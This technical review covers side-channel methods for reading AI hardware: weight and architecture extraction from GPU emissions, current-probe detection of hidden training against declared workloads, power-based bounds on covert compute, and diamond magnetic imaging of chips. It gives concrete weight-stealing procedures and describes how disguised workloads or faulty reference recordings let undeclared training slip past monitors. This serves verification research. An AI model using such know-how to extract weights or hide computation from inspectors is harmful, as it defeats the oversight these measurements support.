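ModelSpy still labelled about 96% of time steps correctly through glass, wood or concrete. Distance reduced accuracy more, to 86.7% at 5 metres and 42.3% at 7 metres. Accuracy also fell on unfamiliar hardware and software. When the team trained ModelSpy on a card from one generation and tested it on a card from the other, it averaged 70.5%. A version trained only on networks running in the software library PyTorch scored 66.9% on networks running in TensorFlow, another library. Training on both raised that score to 95.0%.

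ModelSpy recovers no weights, and Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* notes that it cannot reach the training data or source code either. The timing in its tests was also favourable, because the GPUs processed at least 64 images at once, which made each layer last longer. After filtering, the signal had one sample every tenth of a millisecond. In the earlier example of an H200 generating text, a whole layer takes about that long, so each layer would get only about one sample. Xiao and colleagues recorded traces from larger language models, but they left the reconstruction of models spread over several GPUs to future work, and suggest using several antennas to separate the signals.

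The signal that reveals a model's architecture can also indicate which layer is running at a given moment. For a physical record of activations, this timing is more useful than the architecture, which the model's owner already knows.

### Testing a guess against many traces

No single trace shows a weight clearly, so researchers use correlation analysis, a method developed to extract secret keys from cryptographic chips. They guess the weight's value, predict how the signal should vary from run to run if the guess is right, and compare the prediction with the traces.

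Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by a known input and writes the result into an empty register. The more bits flip, the stronger the emission. If the weight is 3, an input of 3 gives 9, which is 1001 in binary and flips two bits. An input of 5 gives 15, or 1111, and flips four, so the emission should be stronger with the input of 5. If the weight is 5, an input of 3 gives 15, which flips four bits, and an input of 5 gives 25, or 11001, which flips three. The emission should then be stronger with the input of 3.

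With real, noisy traces, the experimenter repeats the comparison over many inputs and calculates the correlation coefficient for each guess:

r = Σ (hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √[ Σ (hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ (tᵢ − t̄)² ]

In run i, hᵢ is the predicted number of bit flips and tᵢ is the signal measured at the moment of the calculation. The bars mark averages over all runs. A correlation of 1 means the prediction and the signal rise and fall together perfectly, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. The guess with the highest correlation is chosen.

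The number of traces needed depends on how much of the signal comes from the register. After N traces, a wrong guess will have a correlation of around 1/√N by chance. Among tens of thousands of wrong guesses, the highest correlation will be four or five times that. If the right guess has a true correlation of only 0.001, it takes about 20 million traces to stand out.

The method also needs a way to deal with one weight at a time. A neural network adds up many products, and nine 8-bit weights together have 2⁷² possible combinations. But a chip usually builds up the sum in stages:

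sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

Once the experimenter knows the earlier sum sⱼ₋₁ and the input xⱼ, they only have to guess the weight wⱼ, so nine weights take 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses.

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) introduced this approach to neural networks in *CSI Neural Network*. They tested two microcontrollers, the simple processors used in appliances and sensors, and opened the package of one to get a better signal. With 1,000 traces in each case, they recovered weights to within about 0.01. They could also count the neurons by looking at a trace, and identify the activation function f from how long it took to run. *BlackJack* (2023) reports that networks copied this way lost less than 1% of their accuracy. However, a microcontroller is a far easier target than a GPU because it carries out one multiplication at a time.

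### Weights from CUDA cores and tensor cores

In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues extended correlation analysis to GPUs, using the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small Nvidia modules for devices such as robots and cameras. Their networks ran on CUDA cores, the general-purpose arithmetic circuits of an Nvidia GPU. They removed the heatsinks, cooled the chips with a fan and held a small magnetic probe between capacitors in the power-supply circuit.

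On the Jetson Nano, researchers recovered 9,564 weights and biases (constants that a layer adds to its sums) from the first two layers of an image-recognition network, using up to 20 million traces collected over ten days. On the Orin Nano, they recovered 316 weights from the first layer with up to 3 million traces. Some probe positions over the die worked, but the probe did not have to be there. Given enough repetitions, the current feeding the whole GPU carried enough information to identify a single weight, so the main result did not require spatial detail.

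They knew the network's architecture and inputs, and they had an identical device on which they could set the weights themselves. They also reverse-engineered the compiled software to learn the order in which the GPU added the products. Even so, they lacked the computing resources to recover the complete network, which had millions of weights. Once the traces were ready, each 16-bit weight took about six minutes to calculate. At that rate, one machine would need about 91,000 years for the 8-billion-weight language model in the earlier example.

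Larger GPUs contain more streaming multiprocessors, the repeated blocks that hold the arithmetic circuits. The Jetson Nano has one and an H200 has 132. For a large network on a larger GPU, *BarraCUDA* suggests placing several probes to record all the multiprocessors in parallel. This would be an array of radio-frequency sensors over an AI processor, but the paper only suggests it, and the purpose is to steal weights.

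In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) turned to tensor cores, again on a Jetson Orin Nano. They photographed the die in infrared light to locate the multiprocessors, then held the probe above or beside one quarter of a multiprocessor, a section with its own tensor core and registers.

Parallel work usually adds noise, but *Kraken* exploits it. A single tensor-core instruction in the test network multiplied the same weight by 16 different inputs. Instead of predicting the bit flips in one register, the team predicted the total for all 16:

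P = Σᵢ D(sᵢ, sᵢ′), for i = 1 to 16

Here sᵢ is the old content of a register, sᵢ′ is the new content, and D is the number of bits that differ between them. These registers receive the tensor core's finished results, so the method reads its output, not the steps inside it.

With this model, the team recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network. *Kraken* gives the average number of traces per weight as 100,000 in one sentence and 300,000 in another, and contrasts this with the millions that *BarraCUDA* needed. The size of the improvement is unclear because *BarraCUDA* also reports an average of 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same type of module, though at a lower clock speed and without tensor cores. The GPU uses each weight several times in a run, and the team got a clearer improvement by combining the signals from three of those uses, which ranked the correct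 value of one weight first after about 10,000 traces.

Recovering the weights required control over the inputs. Each result combined four weights, so the team set three of the four inputs to zero to isolate one weight. Recovery also depended on the multiprocessor's position, and the team could not recover every weight from some multiprocessors.

The second half of *Kraken* reports measurements taken at a distance from an RTX 4090 graphics card running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The team placed an antenna 25 centimetres from the card, or 100 centimetres away behind glass, and tuned the receiver to the processor's clock frequency. The memory clock radiates more strongly, but they expected the processor clock to carry more information about the numbers being processed. The signal showed one visible burst per generated token, so they could count the tokens.

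They also tested whether the signal depended on a single weight by statistically comparing runs recorded with the weight fixed and runs recorded with it changing at random. After 300,000 traces, the two sets differed clearly. This kind of test can show that a weight affects the signal, but it does not give the weight's value.

Horvath and colleagues tried to recover a weight with the antenna 100 centimetres away, assuming they already knew the other seven of the eight weights in a sum. They used 4,000 different inputs and recorded each 500 times, for a total of 2 million traces, then ranked 5,106 possible values for the eighth weight. In the three cases shown, the true value ranked 1st, 5th and 12th. Random guessing would rank it around 2,550th on average, so the antenna did pick up information about the weight. However, knowing the other seven weights made the task far easier. Without them,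 the team estimates that finding each weight would take up to 2⁴⁴ guesses, or about 18 trillion.

A real language model is even harder to attack because each token enters it as a fixed list of numbers, so an outsider can choose the words of a prompt but cannot set individual inputs to zero. *Kraken* describes the distant attack as a proof of concept that is not yet practical. It also cautions that longer conductors on the board, rather than the die, may emit most of the signal. In that case, the signal at the antenna would contain little information about where on the die the activity took place.

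| Experiment | Chip | Sensor position | Traces | Recovered | Known or controlled beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues | Several GPU models | Millimetres from the power cable | One | Architecture | Input size; similar GPU for training |
| Liang and colleagues | RTX 2080 | 2 metres | One, or several for similar layers | Types and sizes of the larger layers | Similar GPU for comparison |
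| Xiao and colleagues (ModelSpy) | Five RTX 30 and 40 cards | Usually 1 metre; usable to about 6 | One | Architecture, with about one error per seven layers | Ideally the GPU model and software library |
| Horvath and colleagues (*BarraCUDA*) | Jetson Nano, CUDA cores | Between supply capacitors | Up to 20 million | 9,564 weights and biases | Architecture, inputs, identical device |
| Horvath and colleagues (*BarraCUDA*) | Jetson Orin Nano, CUDA cores | Between supply capacitors | Up to 3 million | 316 weights | As above |
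| Horvath and colleagues (*Kraken*) | Jetson Orin Nano, tensor cores | Over or beside part of a multiprocessor | 100,000 or 300,000 on average | All 288 weights of one layer | Architecture; three of every four inputs set to zero |
| Horvath and colleagues (*Kraken*) | RTX 4090 | 100 centimetres, behind glass | 2 million | One weight ranked first, two ranked close to the top | Architecture, inputs and seven of every eight weights |

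### Reading a reflection

All the sensors so far are passive: they pick up what the chip emits. In backscattering, the experimenter aims a radio signal at the chip and measures what comes back. The share of the signal that returns is

Γ = (Z_chip − Z_probe) / (Z_chip + Z_probe)

where Z is impedance, a measure of how strongly a circuit opposes an alternating current. If the two impedances are equal, nothing reflects. With 50 ohms for the probe and 100 ohms for the chip, a third of the signal's amplitude returns. If activity in the chip raises its impedance to 101 ohms, the share grows from 33.3% to 33.8%, and the receiver can follow that change over time.

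The impedance varies because a transistor conducts when it is on and mostly blocks current when it is off. *Reflecthernet* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which someone deliberately attaches a single transistor to a data line and a small antenna. A 1 on the line switches the transistor on and a 0 switches it off, so the reflected signal carries the data. A contactless tag works similarly and sends data to a reader by changing how it reflects the reader's signal. A processor has no such antenna, and its reflection combines the effects of all its billions of transistors.

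A reflection depends on the state of the circuit as well as on changes in current, so in principle it could reveal something about a transistor that is holding a steady value, which a pickup coil cannot do. Reflections can also be measured through some shielding. In *ShieldBypass*, Awal and Rahman (2026) covered a simple processor with three kinds of metal shield and ran three programs on it, one that idled, one that blinked a light and one that did heavy arithmetic. The shields made the chip's own emissions much less useful for telling the programs apart, but the reflections still differed. The experimenters could pick radio frequencies at which the shields worked poorly.

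Awal and Rahman distinguished whole programs from one another, but not the data inside them. They averaged 100 acquisitions for each trace while the program repeated the same activity. Backscattering also sends energy into the chip, so it does not meet Prezioso and colleagues' condition that their imagined instrument should not disturb the machine.

### Fixed weights and one-off activations

Correlation analysis works on weights because they are the same in every run. The noise differs between traces, so it gradually cancels over many of them, while the weight's contribution remains. An activation changes with the text, and the GPU may compute it only once, which may leave too few traces for the noise to cancel.

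Averaging N traces reduces random noise by a factor of √N, which is about 316 for 100,000 traces, the lower of *Kraken*'s two averages. To get the same result from a single event, a sensor would need a signal about 316 times stronger relative to the noise. Even then, it would identify only one 8-bit number, and each layer of a large language model has thousands of activations for every token.

Activations affect the emissions. In one of *Kraken*'s tests at a distance, the signal differed between fixed and random inputs, but the test used 50,000 traces and had the GPU process 32 copies of the same input at once. By contrast, Maia and colleagues found that the signal from the power cable depended on the type of operation, not the values in it, so a single trace gave them the layers but not those values.

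Someone who controls the machine could replay a prompt thousands of times and average the activations too, if the software did exactly the same calculations in the same order each time. But that person could usually copy the activations through software, and the method would not help with a conversation that happens only once.

The most encouraging result for reading activations comes from the microcontroller work, in which Batina and colleagues recovered a network's inputs from a single measurement once they knew its weights. The network multiplies each input by many different weights, so a guess about one input can be tested many times against the same trace. The owner of a language model also knows its weights, and the model multiplies each activation by thousands of them. But the microcontroller does its multiplications one after another, while a GPU does thousands in the same clock cycle,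 and its tensor cores add several products together before writing a result. In the Llama test, each sum contained eight products, so a guess about one activation would have to account for seven other unknown activations.

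## What can a current probe on the power supply tell about the workload?

One recording of the supply current is usually enough to recognise what kind of work a GPU is doing, whereas recovering a single weight took thousands of recordings at best. A classifier given five seconds of supply current can distinguish training a model from running a finished one, and both from unrelated work such as sorting. The current gives much less information about how many operations the GPU has performed, because the energy per operation varies widely.

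### How a Rogowski probe works

A Rogowski coil is a long, thin coil of wire bent into a loop around a cable. Like the wire loops that researchers hold near a chip, it responds only to changes in the magnetic field. *Simplifying Rogowski Coil Modeling* gives its output voltage as

u = −M × dI/dt

where I is the current in the cable and M is a constant that depends on the coil's shape and number of turns. Electronics in the probe add up these changes over time to recover the current. The coil has no iron core, so large currents do not saturate it, and many models open, so an inspector can fit one without cutting the cable. The loop has to enclose only the wires that carry current to the GPU. If it also enclosed the return wires, the two magnetic fields would cancel.

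The probe on the H200 at Amodo Design detects changes in current at frequencies from 34 hertz to 30 megahertz and outputs 50 millivolts per amp. If the current swings by 10 amps a thousand times a second, the output swings by half a volt, but a constant 40 amps gives the same reading as no current. The probe also misses the current the card draws through its slot on the motherboard. It therefore can't measure total power, and studies that use it rely on the pattern of the fluctuations.

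A training step can last about a second, which is too slow for the probe to follow directly. However, the faster fluctuations become stronger and weaker as the step proceeds. Software can track their strength by calculating an envelope:

e = √(average of I² over 2 milliseconds)

Here I is the probe's reading, which excludes the steady part of the current. The envelope can rise and fall once a second even though the probe filters out a 1-hertz current.

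### Sorting workloads from five seconds of current

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces from one H200 at 10 million samples a second. Seventeen language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, each ran inference, which processes text without changing the weights, and three kinds of training. One kind updated all the weights, another updated a small set of added weights, and the third processed several batches of text before each update. They recorded each model ten times on each of these four workloads, for 680 traces. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, copying memory and leaving the GPU idle.

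Gargiulo and Kulp reduced each trace to 30 numbers, none of which depends on the signal's overall strength. Twenty-two describe how the signal's power is spread over different frequencies, and the rest describe its envelope, such as how regularly it repeats. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, first classified each workload as AI or not, and a second forest separated training from inference. They tested the forests on language models that were absent from the forests' training data.

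The classifier was right 97% of the time. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time, because 510 of the traces were training. To check that the result did not depend on this large class, they also calculated an F1 score for each class:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For training, precision is the fraction of traces the classifier labelled as training that were training, and recall is the fraction of training traces that it found. The macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the three classes with equal weight, was 0.955, where 1 is perfect.

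These figures come from favourable conditions. Each workload ran in a loop for the whole recording, and every training trace contained at least one full weight update. The inference traces contained only prefill, the processing of prompts, although a real server also spends much of its time generating answers.

The accuracy also depends on the analysis. Kimpson reanalysed the same traces with 25 features at 200,000 samples a second and reached 91% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.891. The choice of features may matter more than the lower sampling rate, which probably does not explain the gap, since Gargiulo and Kulp still got 95% at about 150,000 samples a second.

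### Why training shows, and why slow signals are enough

Inference consists of forward passes, in which the model's layers process the input one after another. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and an optimiser update, which changes the weights. The forward and backward passes keep the arithmetic circuits busy. The update does little arithmetic for each weight but moves a lot of data, so memory speed probably limits it. The current fluctuates less during the update, which leaves a dip in the envelope.

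Gargiulo and Kulp measured the dip as

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the envelope) / (median of the envelope)

During steady forward and backward passes, the dip's depth is close to zero. An idle GPU is also quiet, but the frequencies that remain differ from those in an update. During an update, most of the remaining power is below 10 kilohertz. When the GPU is idle, high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kilohertz dominate.

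Nearly all the fluctuation in the supply current is slow. Less than 1.5% of the signal's power was above 20 kilohertz in the forward pass, the backward pass, the update and inference, and these four differed most clearly below 200 hertz. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 samples a second, classification accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%. Kimpson found that 99.3% of the variance in a training trace was below 20 kilohertz. Because 20 kilohertz is roughly the upper limit of human hearing, the converter in an ordinary sound card would be fast enough for this kind of classification.

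The supply-current signal is far too slow for reading activations. With nothing above 20 kilohertz, it contains at most 40,000 independent values a second, or four in the tenth of a millisecond that a layer takes in the earlier example. The layer computes thousands of activations in that time. Faster signals reach the board, but Horvath and colleagues needed many repeated traces to recover weights from them.

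The slowest part of the training rhythm may be detectable much further away. Many GPUs training one model together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and they draw less power during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the power draw of a whole data centre and tracked this rhythm as it drifted. With five-minute recordings and at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The study had no measurements from a real facility, and any other load with a similar rhythm would also trigger the detector.

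### Checking the work an operator has declared

A classifier like Gargiulo and Kulp's must learn from examples of training workloads. In the November 2026 study, Kimpson tested a method that needs only examples of permitted work. The operator declares what the GPU will run, the inspector records the current while it runs, and a detector later flags anything that looks different from those recordings.

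Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200, in 62 runs, at about 200,000 samples a second. The AI workloads used a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was generating text, processing prompts and idling. The detector was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random. A five-second window that differs from the declared work tends to be separated from the rest after few splits, which gives it a high score. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of windows in separate recordings of declared work would exceed it. The monitor checked a new, overlapping window every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

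The detector flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing hidden training. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared inference. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, and the median detection delay was 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases, an alarm was already on when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as detected if no more than a fifth of the windows between episodes in the same run exceeded the threshold.

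The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for nearly all of that time. The test day included less than half an hour of declared text generation and no prompt processing. The monitor raised no alarms during the text generation, but with so little data the true false-alarm rate could be as high as six an hour. The detector's scores for declared and undeclared work were also close together. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and most kinds of undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71.

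The reference recordings are the method's weak point. When Kimpson included only text generation in them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle, which an inspector would notice immediately. It was more dangerous to leave idling out of the recordings used to train the detector on normal activity but include it in those used to set the threshold. The threshold then rose from 0.629 to 0.786, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly. Running some known training as a test would expose the fault, because the working monitor flagged all of it and the faulty one flagged 0.17%.

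Reference recordings also need to cover several days. With a reference recorded in a few minutes, 29% of the text generation from other days was flagged as abnormal, compared with 11% of the rest of the run the reference came from. Kimpson used one small model, and a company serving many models to changing numbers of users would have far more declared work to record.

An alarm from this detector means that the work is undeclared, but not necessarily that it is training. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged a run that went through all the computation of training but discarded every update, so the model learned nothing. The current shows which operations the GPU carries out, but not what happens to the results.

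### The chip's own counters

Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% accuracy with the GPU's own telemetry, slightly better than the current probe's 97%, but their task was easier because they did not have to distinguish inference from non-AI work. They tested much more hardware, with 1,404 runs on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop card to a B200 data-centre GPU. When they left one GPU model out of the training data, the classifier still labelled at least 99% of ordinary workloads on it correctly. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single card, so it is unclear how well their classifier would work on others.

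Deliberately disguising the workload lowers detection with either method. In the hardest cases, detection fell to 43% with the telemetry and 48% with the probe, but adding a test for the update's dip raised the probe's figure to at least 98%.

### Detecting hidden cryptocurrency mining

A magnetic sensor can also work from outside the computer's case. *MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a $3 sensor attached to the side of a PC to detect malware that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's GPU. The sensor measures the magnetic field of the power cables, and a separate small computer analyses the readings. That computer has no network connection, so the malware cannot reach it.

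On a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, mining produced a clear peak at about 1.5 kilohertz, which did not appear during AI training, graphics, video decoding or a physics simulation. Mining calculates the same function, a hash, over and over with different inputs. The GPU starts as many of these calculations as fit into its registers, finishes them and starts the next batch. Each batch produces one peak in the magnetic field, so the frequency is

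f = hashes per second / hashes per batch

The card has 28 multiprocessors, each with about 65,500 registers. If a hash needs 80 registers, about 819 hashes fit on a multiprocessor at once, but the GPU runs them in groups of 32, so the limit is 800 per multiprocessor, or 22,400 on the card. At 33 million hashes a second, the card finishes 1,473 batches of 22,400 a second, close to the measured peak. Across 14 GPU models, frequencies calculated this way differed from the measured ones by 4.5% on average. Mining is unusually easy to detect because it steadily repeats one short calculation.

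MagTracer detected 98.6% of one-second mining traces and wrongly flagged less than 0.7% of other traces on every GPU model. It still detected more than 98% with the sensor 28 centimetres from a plastic panel. Jay Abbott, a security consultant, told Communications of the ACM that he wanted to see the false-positive rate for work similar to mining, such as password cracking or rendering. The 80 non-mining tasks included five in cryptography and eleven in games and graphics, which partly addresses his concern.

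### Why one power trace fits many computations

Suppose an inspector has a perfect power meter, which also measures steady power. Kimpson and colleagues considered this case in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* and found that it still leaves a basic ambiguity. The total energy over a period is

E = r × C + E₀

where C is the number of operations, r is the average energy per operation and E₀ is the energy that goes to everything else, such as leakage and cooling. Even if the inspector knows E₀, the meter gives only the product of r and C.

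On an A100, the energy per operation, r, ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format and partly on the numbers themselves. 100 joules could therefore correspond to anywhere from about 5 trillion to 127 trillion operations.

The team then calculated how much undeclared computation could go unnoticed. Their measure, β, is the number of undeclared operations that the meter cannot rule out, divided by the number the GPU could have performed in that time in the declared number format. They assumed that the declared work really ran and that the inspector could confirm its format, 16-bit numbers. The energy measurement then gives the limit

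β = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔP₀ / (r_hidden × F)

Here h is the fraction of the GPU's capacity that the declared work uses. The declared work could take from r_low = 1.10 to r_high = 2.19 picojoules per operation, and undeclared work takes at least r_hidden = 0.51. The uncertainty in the power used for everything else, ΔP₀, was 41 watts, and F is the GPU's peak speed, 312 trillion operations a second. At h = 0.42, the first term is 0.90 and the second is 0.26, so the total is 1.16. This is the worst case, because a higher h would create more uncertainty about the energy but leave less time for undeclared work. The result can exceed 1 because the GPU can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

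The bound of 1.16 is cautious because it assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its least favourable value at once. Comparisons of real runs with the same total energy showed that at least 0.41 is possible. The true worst case for this GPU therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, which is too much for most agreements that limit computation.

More information or stronger assumptions lower the bound. Each row of the table keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

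| Added condition | Bound on undeclared computation, as a fraction of declared-format capacity |
|---|---|
| The inspector confirms the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The inspector re-runs the declared work to measure its energy, and knows the GPU's clock speed and where its data was stored | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work takes at least as much energy per operation as the language-model layers that the team measured | 0.071 |
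| Power used for everything else is that of a GPU in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

The largest reduction depends on knowing the clock speed, because the supply voltage in the switching-power formula changes with it. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1, and nobody has yet deployed a reliable way to get it without trusting the operator. The team suggests an antenna beside the rack might pick it up. They also assumed energy per operation would differ by only 0.05 picojoules between the inspector's GPU and the operator's. Three other A100s agreed with the first to within 2–3%, but the team did not test other types of GPU.

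The bound uses only total energy. The timing of the fluctuations adds information, which is why a classifier can recognise training even when the number of operations is uncertain. But a classifier chooses among a handful of workloads, while reading activations would mean choosing among an enormous number of possible sets of values.

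## What can diamond quantum sensors see on a working chip?

A diamond sensor can map the magnetic field over several square millimetres of a chip and distinguish wires about 10 micrometres apart, whereas a current probe gives one reading at a time for a whole GPU. Researchers have used such maps to find which parts of a chip are active, and in one experiment they traced test currents inside an Nvidia GPU. The currents in these maps were steady. Diamond sensors can also measure fields that change within nanoseconds, but so far only when the signal repeats or continues for seconds to hours.

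### From green light to a field map

Diamond is a lattice of carbon atoms. In an NV centre, a nitrogen atom replaces one carbon atom and the site next to it is empty. The electrons trapped there behave like a tiny magnet, a property called spin. This spin has three possible states, labelled 0, +1 and −1.

An NV centre absorbs green light and gives off red light. It glows less brightly in the +1 or −1 state than in state 0, because its electrons often lose the absorbed energy by a route that produces no red light. That route usually leads to state 0, so the green light also resets the centre.

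Microwaves can move a centre from state 0 to one of the dimmer states, but only at the right frequency. Without a magnetic field, this frequency is about 2.87 gigahertz for both dim states. A field B along the line from the nitrogen atom to the empty site splits it in two:

f± = D ± γB

Here D is 2.87 gigahertz and γ is 28 gigahertz per tesla. A field of 1 microtesla moves one frequency up by 28 kilohertz and the other down by the same amount. To measure the field, an instrument steps through microwave frequencies, finds the two at which the red light dims, and divides half the difference between them by γ. Warming the diamond changes D, which moves both frequencies in the same direction, so software can separate a change in temperature from a change in field.

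A quantum diamond microscope makes this measurement at many points at once. A diamond plate about 4 millimetres wide lies on the chip, with a thin layer of NV centres facing the circuit. A laser illuminates the layer, a wire loop supplies the microwaves, and a camera photographs the red glow at each microwave frequency. Together, the photographs provide a spectrum for each pixel, which software uses to calculate the magnetic field at that spot.

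The centres lie along four different directions in the crystal, and each responds mainly to the field along its own direction. Software combines the four readings to calculate the field's strength and direction. A permanent magnet beside the diamond keeps the four sets of dips apart. Researchers usually also record a map with the test current off and subtract it to remove the fields of the magnet and of magnetic parts in the package.

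### Noise, time and the number of centres

The red light dims only slightly at each resonance, often by about 1%, so a good measurement needs a lot of light. Photons arrive at random, and this randomness limits the smallest field that a pixel can detect. For an ideal instrument that wastes no time between readings, the limit is roughly

δB ≈ 1 / (2πγC √(N n τ T))

where

- C is the contrast, the fraction by which the light dims;
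- N is the number of NV centres that contribute to the pixel;
- n is the number of photons the camera detects from each centre per reading;
- τ is the time for which a centre senses the field before each reading;
- T is the total measuring time.

Measuring for four times as long, or using four times as many centres, halves the noise. Basso, Kehayias and colleagues (2024), in *Wide-field microwave magnetic field imaging with nitrogen-vacancy centers in diamond*, used a similar formula to predict noise of 0.67 microtesla after one second in a pixel 1.2 micrometres wide. Their instrument came close, with noise of about 0.7 microtesla per measurement point.

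Finer images are noisier because a smaller pixel contains fewer centres. Oliver, Martynowych and colleagues used a diamond with about two usable centres per million carbon atoms, in a layer 1.7 micrometres thick, for *Vector Magnetic Current Imaging of an 8 nm Process Node Chip*. That is roughly 600,000 centres under each square micrometre. Halving a pixel's width would leave a quarter as many centres in it and double the noise. A thicker layer would add centres, but the extra ones would lie further from the circuit and blur the image.

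Superconducting magnetic sensors, known as SQUIDs, are about ten times more sensitive than diamond sensors, according to Oliver and colleagues. But a SQUID has to scan the chip point by point and stay extremely cold, and its insulated housing keeps it hundreds of micrometres from the chip. Diamond sensors work at room temperature and can touch the chip's surface.

A diamond sensor's noise falls only with the square root of measurement time, which is a serious obstacle to recording a running model. In the ring-oscillator experiment, Turner and colleagues measured for about five minutes per NV direction and reached a noise level of 20 nanotesla. At the same sensitivity, a measurement lasting a tenth of a millisecond, about the time the 8-billion-weight model in the earlier example takes to run one layer, would have noise of about 35 microtesla, more than twice the strongest field they measured.

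### Maps of circuits

Turner and colleagues tested whether a magnetic map could show what a chip was doing. They used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can configure, and placed clusters of oscillators in four regions. With the packaging removed, they mapped an area of 3.7 by 3.7 millimetres at a resolution of about 10 micrometres. The field was strongest on the side of the map where the active oscillators were.

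When the experiment was repeated on an intact chip, with about 500 micrometres of packaging between the diamond and the die, the resolution worsened to about 500 micrometres. A trained classifier could still tell from the map which of a few known activity patterns was running.

Most large processors, including GPUs, are harder to image because they are flip chips. The die lies upside down in its package, so a sensor on top faces the back of the silicon, with the transistors and wires on the far side. In a follow-up experiment the same year, members of the team ground the silicon of a flip-chip FPGA from about 700 micrometres to 12. The map again covered 3.7 by 3.7 millimetres, and clusters of 200 oscillators appeared in the right places. The individual supply wires did not appear, because another 10 micrometres of wiring lay between the transistors and the thick power layers.

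Oliver and colleagues imaged an Nvidia GA106, a consumer GPU with 13.25 billion transistors that Samsung made in its 8-nanometre process. Nvidia supplied the test devices and design information. The researchers thinned the silicon to 5 micrometres and placed the diamond over one edge of the die. With no model running on the GPU, they applied a voltage to two pins of the test port, which engineers use to check a chip, and imaged the resulting steady current.

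The two wires were 11 micrometres wide and at one point 8 micrometres apart. With 1 volt on one of them, the field was about 1 microtesla, and the current's path was visible to the edge of the die. When both wires carried current at the same small voltage, one wire's field hid the other's. The researchers could distinguish them only after reversing the voltage on one wire and making it several times larger.

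The solder bumps also interfered with the measurement. They contain nickel, which the microscope's magnet magnetised, and near the bumps the nickel's field was much stronger than the current's. The researchers could subtract this background only while it stayed constant. Heat from the test current was enough to change the nickel's magnetism, so they held the chip at a fixed temperature. A GPU running a model would produce far more heat, and its temperature would vary with its workload.

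The experiment shows that diamond can image currents in a modern GPU die, but the wires carrying them were far larger than the structures in the GPU's logic circuits. The GPU averages 48 transistors per square micrometre, so even at the microscope's best resolution of about 1 micrometre, each pixel would combine the fields of dozens of transistors and the wires above and below them.

### Working back to the currents

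Calculating a chip's currents from a map of their magnetic field is an inverse problem. If all the current flows in one flat layer at a known distance from the sensor, software can find the only solution. In three dimensions there are many solutions, because different arrangements of current at different depths can produce the same field at the sensor. Measuring for longer is not enough to tell these arrangements apart.

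Oliver and colleagues demonstrated one way around it on a custom circuit board with several layers of wiring. They sent current through each of three layers separately, then through all three together, and mapped the field each time. They then subtracted the maps of the top and bottom layers from the combined map to recover the pattern of currents in the middle layer, 67 micrometres below the surface. The wires were 76 micrometres wide. The method needs a map of every other layer's field, which is easy to get on a test board but not on a processor, where the layers work together. The researchers propose training neural networks to estimate each layer's contribution, with the chip's design as a guide.

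The shape of the field can also reveal depth. For a long wire at depth z, the sideways part of the field at the sensor is

B = μ₀Iz / [2π(x² + z²)]

where I is the current and x is the sideways distance from the wire. The field falls to half its peak at x = z, so a deeper wire produces a wider bump.

Garsi, Stöhr and colleagues used this relation on a test chip for car radar in *Non-invasive imaging of three-dimensional integrated circuit activity using quantum defects in diamond* (2021). They glued a diamond to the chip, with the NV centres a few hundred nanometres from its surface, and mapped an area of 90 by 90 micrometres. The bumps had two characteristic widths, which corresponded to wires 4.5 and 8.5 micrometres from the sensor.

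They compared a working chip with a defective one that looked identical under an ordinary microscope. The peak field was 513 microtesla on the working chip and 73 microtesla on the defective one. They concluded from the pattern of losses, without using the chip's design, that the fault lay in the deeper layer. But the chip carried a steady 19.8 milliamps through a few wide wires. The currents they fitted in the working chip ranged from 3.5 to 11.8 milliamps, at least 50 times the 70-microamp pulse from a single gate in the earlier example. Fitting the fields of thousands of overlapping wires would be much harder.

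Garsi and colleagues describe the method as capable of resolution below 1 micrometre, but note that a chip's protective layers limit it to a few micrometres in practice. To improve the resolution, they suggest combining the magnetic map with the chip's layout, taken from the design files or from X-ray images.

In *Sensing Electric Currents in an a-IGZO TFT-Based Circuit* (2025), researchers also used diamond to image a small circuit of thin-film transistors that copies a current at a fixed ratio. They measured the current in two of its internal paths, at least one of which ordinary test methods could not access directly.

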